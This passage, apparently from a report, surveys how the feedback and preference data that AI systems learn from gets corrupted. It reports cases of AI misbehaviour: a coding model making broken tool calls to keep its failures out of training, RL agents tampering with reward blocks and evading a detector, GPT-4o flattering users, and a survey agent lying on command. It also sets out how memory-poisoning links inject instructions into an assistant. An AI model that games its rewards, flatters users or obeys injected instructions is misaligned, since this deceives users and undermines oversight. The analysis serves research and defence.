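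A learner in a live product can also alter the data it learns from. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and can release an updated version every five hours. The model calls tools to read files and run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example that contained an incorrect call. The model then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data.

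Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at a hard task 20% of the time. Attempting the task then has an expected reward of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a broken call. The company solved this problem by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company changed the reward after noticing that the number of edits was falling. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for code, but users who enjoy being flattered have less reason to complain.

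### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In a live product, it can be hard to measure how far the record differs from what people actually reported. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which researchers can measure this difference exactly. An agent moves around and collects apples. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks on the ground, and the agent reads that distance. Most simulations instead deliver feedback through a protected channel.

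The agent can pick up the blocks. Moving one falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading from then on. The researchers know both the number the simulator wrote and the number the agent read, so they can measure tampering as the difference.

Kumar and colleagues intend a moved block to represent either a false report of someone's satisfaction or a lasting change in that person's preferences. But the experiments contain no people, so they directly measure an altered record. A real change in preferences might be gradual or hard to reverse, and the person might come to approve of it, but a moved block cannot represent any of these features.

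In the main test, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to positions that showed a high reward.

### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues used this world to test decoupled approval, which applies decoupled feedback to actions instead of places. The supervisor's rating is meant to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the learner only has to maximise its next rating.

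One safe arrangement would be to have a person rate every action before the learner takes it. Tampering could then not affect its own rating, but the learner would have to wait for an answer at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy $\pi$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for a rating of the other, $k$. The answer $\tilde d$ may be corrupted by whatever $a$ did to the channel. The learner then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ as if it had taken $k$:

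$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. A high answer makes $k$ more likely in future.

In the earlier example, tidying deserved a rating of 3, tampering deserved 1, and tampering added 10 to the next answer. Suppose the learner currently chooses each action half the time, and a single parameter controls its preference for tidying. Leaving out $\alpha$, a rating of tidying then adds half the answer to this parameter, and a rating of tampering subtracts half the answer from it.

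| Action taken | Action rated | Answer received | Push towards tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Tidy | 3 | +1.5 |
| Tidy | Tamper | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tamper | Tidy | 13 | +6.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 11 | −5.5 |

An ordinary approval learner always requests feedback on the action it has just taken, so only the top and bottom rows apply. Their values average −2, which pushes the learner towards tampering. For a decoupled learner, all four rows occur equally often. Their values average +0.5, the same as if tampering had no effect on the answers.

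The same cancellation happens for any policy. If the corruption adds an amount $c$ that doesn't depend on the question, its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

We can separate the two averages because the learner draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second average is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The bonus still makes single updates larger and more erratic, as the last two rows of the table show. Decoupling removes the systematic reward for tampering but adds no incentive to avoid it.

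The next table shows the results of the apple test. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the true number by more than 10. They applied approval to two standard methods, policy gradients (the update above) and Q-learning.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
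| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives a baseline for accidental tampering. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on the blocks has no reason to move them, but it sometimes knocks into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matches this baseline. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from maximising one rating at a time, because a short-sighted agent doesn't make a detour to reach the blocks. It still tampers when it passes close to them while collecting apples, and decoupling reduces this.

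The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but a new agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The chatbot that stopped inventing bookings and began to discourage them had adapted to its judge in a similar way.

These conditions favoured decoupled approval. Moving a block shifts any stored number by roughly the same distance, which is close to what the proof assumes. A flattered user, by contrast, may rate flattery itself more generously. The ratings also came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so it simulated a supervisor who understood the consequences of every action.

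### Approval that looks ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted supervisor. It rewards each step partly by the supervisor's forecast of how useful that step will be. Training uses only the reward for the current step, so the learner gains nothing at later steps from interfering with the evaluation earlier. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write trivially easy tests, but MONA did not.

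Another test used a small grid where the agent could block a camera and then score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the published data that an ordinary learner did this in 91.5% of cases. A MONA learner with approval from an ideal supervisor never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal supervisor with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little.

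Both camera experiments concern an altered record. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a learner from gaming the feedback in a single step, for example through flattery. The therapy and political conversations lasted only one turn, so a short-sighted chatbot would have had the same incentive to please the user. The incentive to plan ahead and cheat can also return if the supervisor's forecasts depend on what actually happens after each action.

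### Recommenders that change what users want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured changes in what simulated users wanted. Kinds of content were arranged around a circle, and each user's taste was a direction on it. Users usually chose items close to their taste, which drifted towards what they expected the recommender to offer. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

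A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly all users to the same part of the circle. A short-sighted one had the same effect, but weaker. The table gives three scores for the items that users chose, based on their tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Tastes after random items |
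|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender did best on the usual measure, shown in the first column of scores, but its users would have been better off with the short-sighted recommender according to both other measures. The clicks were genuine and the users sincerely liked what they chose, so a learner that inferred their preferences perfectly from the record would have concluded that the recommender was serving them well.

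Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, and they don't claim that real tastes change in this way. The result shows that an engagement-maximising recommender can exploit this weakness if it exists, but not how common it is.

A company can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from past recommendations and choices. The model underestimated the harm from the unpenalised long-term recommender, giving it a score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes when the true score was −0.08, but it still ranked the penalised recommender higher. A penalised recommender trained entirely on users simulated by this model had a true score of 5.61 by initial tastes, close to the 6.21 in the table.

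The estimates depend on an assumption about how users with a given taste choose items, although moderate errors in that assumption did little damage in the tests. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes in preferences from bad ones. It would count against a recommender that introduced someone to jazz they came to love as well as one that drew them into a gambling habit, unless the designers had already listed the first change as acceptable.

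## What has happened to deployed systems

Manipulation is harder to establish in a deployed system than in an experiment, where the researchers created the false records themselves. Somebody first has to notice that the evidence looks wrong, then find out who changed it and whether the change affected a decision. Few investigations get that far, so how much is known varies a great deal from one real case to another.

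### A comment counter that anyone could raise

Many US federal agencies collect public comments on proposed rules through the website regulations.gov. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count shown for a proposal. A person who attached a file could state that it contained comments from several people and enter a number up to 999,999, which the site added to the public total without checking.

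*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test of this weakness. A Bureau of Land Management notice had 310 comments on the morning of 16 July 2026. The testers submitted one comment that claimed to represent 999,999 people or organisations, and the next day the site showed a total of more than a million.

Journalists had been relying on these totals. McKenzie (2026), for instance, reported 496,769 comments on a proposal to give political appointees power over which research the government funds. Only a little over 50,000 were then visible, and the July post argued that the true number was probably close to that. By October the government had posted 164,654, about three times the July estimate, so the press figure was probably about three times too high. The commenters appeared to be overwhelmingly against the proposal whatever the total, but an inflated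 total would mislead anyone who used the number of comments to judge how strongly the public felt.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September and reworded the description of the total six days later. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, dated the removal from Internet Archive copies of the site's code. The question was in a copy saved at 12:15 pm but not in one saved at 3:14 pm. They don't know whether their July test prompted the change.

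GSA did not correct the old totals. The notice used in the test still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted, so the testers' false entry remains in the public record. To look for earlier abuse, Marcum and Haddad randomly sampled 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most, the numbers of comments received and posted were close, but a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about royalty payments showed 91,510 received and none posted.

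Marcum and Haddad can think of no explanation for these two totals except that someone inflated them, but they can't prove it. A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have a harmless cause. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains much of the gap on its recent water rule, for which it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095.

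The question on the form also let organisations legitimately submit thousands of members' comments in a single file. A reader of the July post had audited files from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only in files that did not come from legitimate organisations. The reader warned that organisations would now send their supporters to the site one at a time, which would give officials more to process and make it harder to take part. The reader proposed accepting bulk files only from organisations that supplied a tax number, which would tie each claimed total to an organisation with a reputation to lose.

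### Comments in other people's names

To influence officials who read the comments, an attacker has to supply text and names as well as a high count. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on comments about a Labor Department plan to let retirement savings be invested in private equity and cryptocurrency. According to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*, close to 12,000 supportive comments followed five templates, with the same punctuation and line breaks. Some carried the names of people who had died. A retired professor whose name appeared on another said it did not reflect his views at all.

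The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* reports that the suspect comments arrived in nearly identical daily numbers between 29 April and 5 May and then stopped. The roughly 30,000 opposing comments came in over nine weeks and varied in wording, and almost all of them gave an email address, a city and a state. The suspect comments made up the vast majority of the support for the plan and raised the supportive share of all comments to roughly 30%. Nobody has publicly identified who sent them.

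The Labor Department replied that it considers the substance of a comment, not who wrote it or how many people made the same point. If officials work that way, 12,000 copies of five letters carry no more weight than five letters. But some agencies also track commenters' positions. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to detect the sentiment of comments. Such a tool learns preferences from comments that can be forged, and unless it also checks authorship, it will count each forged letter as another supporter.

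The most disputed recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected rules that would have added a fee to new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most agenda items draw only a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaigning software. A public affairs consultant had used the software to run the opposition campaign.

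The district grew suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata. Its staff then contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied. Two said they had sent the message, and three said they knew nothing about it. This is good evidence that some emails were forged, but the share could be anywhere from under 2% of the 175, if everyone who didn't reply had sent their email, to almost 99%, if none of them had. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

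AI's role in the campaign is also uncertain. After the newspaper published its story, CiviClick's chief executive said the company had not used AI to write these letters, and suggested that the people who denied sending them might have forgotten.

Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the consultant said almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* records that about 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents among them were worried about cost. The vote was 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed it, but it is unknown whether any two would have done so without the emails.

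Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents similarly said they had not sent emails in their names about clean-air rules, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). In North Carolina, officials checked a few of the emails supporting a gas pipeline, and some of the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In both places, the false authorship was discovered only because somebody contacted the people named.

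Several proposed remedies deal with AI authorship instead. A California bill would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. A US House bill (2026) would give each federal agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the tax service had no such policy and that members of the public were using AI to help write comments. Its recommendation that the service create a policy was still open when the report came out in July.

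Whether AI wrote a comment is a separate question from whether the named person sent it. A rule against AI text would catch a resident who used a chatbot to express a sincere opinion, but miss a human who forged a letter in a dead person's name. AI does make forgery harder to spot, because it can write a slightly different letter for every false supporter, whereas the forger in the Labor Department case used only five different letters.

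AI also weakens officials' long-standing assumption that anyone who comments cares about the issue. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who introduced the California bill, points out that commenting used to take some effort. If it takes none, even an authentic comment is weaker evidence of a strong preference. The South Coast district is considering requiring every commenter to prove they are human. Planners have also suggested asking for a postcode, but that would do little against a forger who already has a list of residents' names and addresses.

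### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

AI assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT can remember how a user likes replies to be written, details of past projects, and standing instructions, and use these memories in later conversations. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were trying to promote themselves by planting entries in assistants' memories, a practice the researchers called AI recommendation poisoning.

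The method needs only a link, which a website places behind a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt that the website wrote and included in the link's web address. The assistant receives this prompt as if the visitor had typed it. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. If the assistant saves that instruction, it will treat it from then on as the visitor's own preference.

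This is a form of spoofing, and one false record may be enough to mislead the assistant. Most people have never told their assistant which event-planning service they trust, so the planted entry may be its only evidence of their preference.

Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The report's opening summary lists "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the body lists 50 prompts and more than a dozen industries. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor misreported the finding as more than 50 companies.

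All these figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The count may also miss many attempts, since a button that nobody shared by email would not appear in email traffic.

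Every company involved was a real business, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that make such a button easy to add to a website, including a ready-made software package called CiteMET. The tools' promoters present them as a way to get a company's name into AI memory, much as earlier marketers tried to push websites up the search rankings.

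Copilot now filters known patterns, tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete saved memories. That separation is harder for these links than for most attacks, because the link puts the prompt in the box where the user normally types. Users have to look at their memories for inspection to work, and one that names a respectable company may not seem suspicious. Microsoft also advises organisations to search their email and chat for links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted", but this would miss a prompt that worded the same instruction differently.

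The cases Microsoft observed all used links, but according to the same report, instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages can also alter an assistant's memory when the assistant processes them. An assistant that reads its user's mailbox to learn what the user wants is therefore relying on a channel that almost anyone can write to.

### An update that pleased users too much

A feedback channel can mislead a developer even when nobody attacks it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

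OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

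A small calculation shows how a useful extra signal can have this effect. Suppose that the existing signals score an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering reply two points above the honest one. If the votes have a weight of $w$ and the existing signals a weight of $1-w$, the honest reply's overall lead is

$$(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$$

Training favours honesty when the votes have less than a third of the weight, and flattery when they have more. Near that point, a modest change in the weights would reverse what the model learns, even though every vote is genuine.

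OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they might have contributed to the problem. The case is therefore consistent with the experiments in which chatbots learned to please simulated users, but it is weaker evidence of what users' votes do on their own.

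OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, but the standard tests did not measure flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The user trial was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so during a trial as well. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence.

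Within two days of the full release, OpenAI concluded from early use and feedback that it had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if the trial results were good.

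The sudden change probably helped people notice the problem, since they could compare the model's replies with those of the previous week. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, no single update would have stood out as something to complain about.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two randomly chosen models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better reply. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and publishes the ranking. A high rank brings publicity, which gives developers or their supporters a reason to cheat.

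The hidden names are meant to prevent this, but they are easy to uncover. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the words in 50 replies from each of 22 models to each of many prompts. With well-chosen prompts, it correctly classified whether a reply came from a particular model more than 95% of the time. An attacker could then keep entering such prompts and vote whenever the target model appeared.

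The researchers estimated how much effort this attack would take on a simulated copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes, assuming that the classifier was right 95% of the time. The table shows some of their estimates. The numbers in the last column are much larger because most prompts are answered by two other models.

| Change in the target model's rank | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker must enter |
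|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes. But even moving a model from fifth to first took false votes equal to about 0.2% of the total, because the leading models' scores were close together.

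In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient attack that uses every pair of models, including pairs without the target. Suppose the target has often beaten model S. A false vote for S against some other model raises S's score, which makes the target's past wins over S count for more. The attacker can also vote against the model ranked just above the target whenever that model appears. For each pair, the method picks the vote that most narrows the gap between the target and the model just above it.

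This meant an attacker needed only hundreds of votes to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues count every pair the attacker sees, so their figure should be compared with the last column of the table. The difference from the earlier attack is therefore larger than it first appears.

Both teams demonstrated the weakness using past votes, without manipulating the live site. They told Chatbot Arena about it in August and September 2024. As of January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.

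The site already had bot protection, limits on each user's activity, and a system for spotting malicious users. It was adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. The researchers who worked with the site calculated what such measures would cost an attacker. With no defences, the main expense is building the classifier, at about $440. If the site ignored votes on previously used prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier each time, at about $2.20 per prompt. The 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000. This defence would do little against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer could hide a recognisable pattern in the model's replies.

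Another defence is to look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can avoid it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target is absent. The site could respond by publishing a slightly altered ranking and checking whether any user's votes follow the alterations. Honest users vote on the replies they read, so their votes should still match the true ranking. Larger alterations catch attackers more reliably but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone who consults it.

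None of these measures would stop an attacker who paid many real people to vote, or make rankings less sensitive to a small number of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change the top of a ranking even when no votes were false. Readers should probably treat models with nearly equal scores as tied.

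### Two older cases

The largest documented forgery of public opinion in this field took place in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. In 2021, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the commission received were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

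Forged comments to the FCC on net neutrality came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million supporting repeal. Its marketing contractors offered people free gifts to collect their details, then invented comments in their names, according to WBFO's *AG report* (2021). One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

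The two opposing campaigns forged nearly equal numbers of entries, but that balance is not evidence of what the public wanted. About four-fifths of the record was false, far above the one-half limit for robust learning.

The internet providers paid the contractors more than $4 million, but the investigation found no evidence that the providers had taken part in the fraud or directly known of it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). They may have believed they were buying the support of real people. Paying a contractor for each supporter it finds gives it a reason to invent some, and the company then has as much trouble as the regulator telling which are real.

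The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, more than three years before the findings appeared. After the findings, three companies paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited earnings, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. GAO has recommended that agencies tell the public clearly that they do not verify commenters' identities. This helps readers interpret the record but does not make forgery harder. Comments submitted to the Labor Department in 2026 again included the names of dead people.

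The other well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Some of Tay's worst messages involved no learning, although people often cite it as a system that learned bad values from strangers. Users had discovered that it would repeat whatever they told it to. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can quickly control what a public chatbot says, but much weaker evidence that they can change what it infers about people's preferences.

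### Attacks that nobody counted

Most of the forgeries were discovered because the forgers made careless mistakes, such as using dead people's names or sending thousands of identical letters. A forger who varied the wording, used the names of living people and spread the letters over two months would have avoided these mistakes. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers, and their number can't be used to reliably estimate how many others went undetected.

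Two independent searches of the same channel could be used to estimate the total number of forged campaigns. Suppose one search of a comment site finds 40 campaigns, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all campaigns, the total is about 100. But a campaign that is hard to find in one search is usually hard to find in the other, so the true total would probably be higher. This calculation is not possible for the cases described here, because each investigation examined a different channel and looked for different signs.

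Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts and a way to tell what would have happened without them. For the planted memories, researchers could open each link from test accounts on every major assistant, then ask for a recommendation a week later. An agency that uses AI to sort comments could run the tool twice, with and without the suspect comments. For the retirement plan, a tool that judged every comment correctly would report support of roughly 30% with the suspect comments and far less without them. The gap would measure how much the forgery had distorted the tally, but only evidence from the officials who wrote the final rule could show whether the tally had influenced it.

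## Whether asking or observing people directly is safer

The evidence supports many researchers' expectation that a learner is safer questioning or observing people directly than reading a data stream, but only for some attacks. The Los Angeles air district contacted the people named on suspicious emails and obtained evidence of forgery that the emails alone could not provide, but few people replied.

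### What a question adds

A learner that asks questions can choose the topic. If a file of town plans contains so little about wheelchair access that the topic is easy to poison, the learner could ask 25 randomly chosen residents about it. The attacker would have to know which residents the learner was going to ask in order to prepare false answers.

The operator can also include questions with known answers and see who gets them wrong. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists this among the established checks on paid annotators, but finds that such methods work less well for preference data. Questions with known answers also test attention better than sincerity, because a labeller who plans to lie about the car park can answer everything else correctly.

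Asking people again by another route helps if the routes are separate. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling the town's web form and, independently, a 10% chance of controlling its phone line, the chance of controlling both is 1%. But if residents use the same phone for both and the attacker has taken it over, the second route adds no protection.

Finally, an operator who knows who is answering can count each person once and contact them again. In semi-verified learning, the operator can use a few such answers to find the genuine part of a mostly false archive, but only if the answers come from the people the operator meant to ask.

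### AI systems that take surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. It extracts each question from the web page, including any images or video, and passes it to OpenAI's model o4-mini. The model also receives a persona, which specifies details such as age, education, income and political party, and a record of its earlier answers to keep the new ones consistent. To enter each answer, the program waits for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and makes and corrects typing errors.

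Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each, and it made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks chosen because they are easy for AI and hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

Making the program give false answers about preferences was just as easy. Without special instructions, 38% of its personas chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028. Instructing it to favour Republicans raised this to 97%, and instructing it to favour Democrats lowered it to 1%. The personas' stated party membership barely changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would have seen nothing wrong.

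Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US election. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. A lead of two percentage points in a poll of that size is about 32 people, so 33 extra respondents for the other candidate would reverse it.

These fakes would first have to get into the poll. Westwood expects polls that select people by random phone number or postal address to be largely immune, and polls that anyone can join to be most at risk. Critics add in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) that passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a survey company's panel, because the company can compare a member's behaviour, device and answers across many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code,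 which prevents others from checking the results. One of the critics works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

Field evidence suggests such agents were still rare in early 2026. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of respondents as agents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of older, cruder bots than those of language models.

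Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Even with that result, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so people might have completed all of the few surveys it flagged on most platforms. A more serious doubt is that the trial used only five kinds of agent, and an attacker could build one specifically to avoid detection. Westwood objects that Prolific has not let outside researchers test the tool.

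Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the survey company CloudResearch has since detected fully autonomous agents on its platforms. They make up less than 0.1% of traffic, and most are easy to catch. At that rate, a poll of 1,599 respondents would contain one or two agents, too few to change the leader in any of Westwood's seven polls. At 1%, it would contain about 16, enough to change the leader in the closest poll if they all favoured the trailing candidate. But a company can only count the agents it detects, and an attacker who targeted one poll could raise the share of agents in it above the average.

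### People who let AI answer

A genuine participant can also paste in answers from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in a survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people completed in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. The researchers suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer for every open question, or admitted using AI.

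By this measure, 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm these suspicions, but some answers supported them. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

The suspected AI users were also more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. A learner that took their answers at face value would underestimate how much people care about privacy. But about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so some of the difference may be due to the platform rather than AI use. Xu and Malkin also suggest that some participants used AI for the written answers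 and clicked carelessly through the rest.

Asking people not to use AI may help. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none when the survey asked them not to, though a difference this small could be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an earlier task in which up to 24% of workers used AI despite being told not to. It also reports that AI had evidently shaped up to 45% of submissions in studies by the laboratory behind the paper.

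Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk still used AI when copy and paste was blocked, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some participants may have disabled the code that blocked pasting, since 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data.

Xu and Malkin also sent AI agents to the survey themselves. Agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often said they were AI and declined to answer. A simple question may therefore stop a worker who uses an ordinary commercial agent, but Westwood's results show that an attacker can instruct a model to lie.

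A valid account does not prove who is answering either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker numbers on Facebook. Many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

### Answers that depend on the question

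Even an honest, verified person may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form an opinion only when asked. Their choices then depend on details such as whether a question describes a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. Whoever writes the question can therefore influence the answer without forging anything.

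Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same question again later, rewording it, and changing the order of the options. They also found, in existing preference data, that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators can therefore change the results considerably, but the remaining annotators weren't necessarily right.

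Consistency checks are also poor protection against a deliberate attack. Westwood's program keeps a record of its earlier answers, so it might do better on such a check than an undecided resident. Excluding inconsistent respondents could then remove the resident but not the program.

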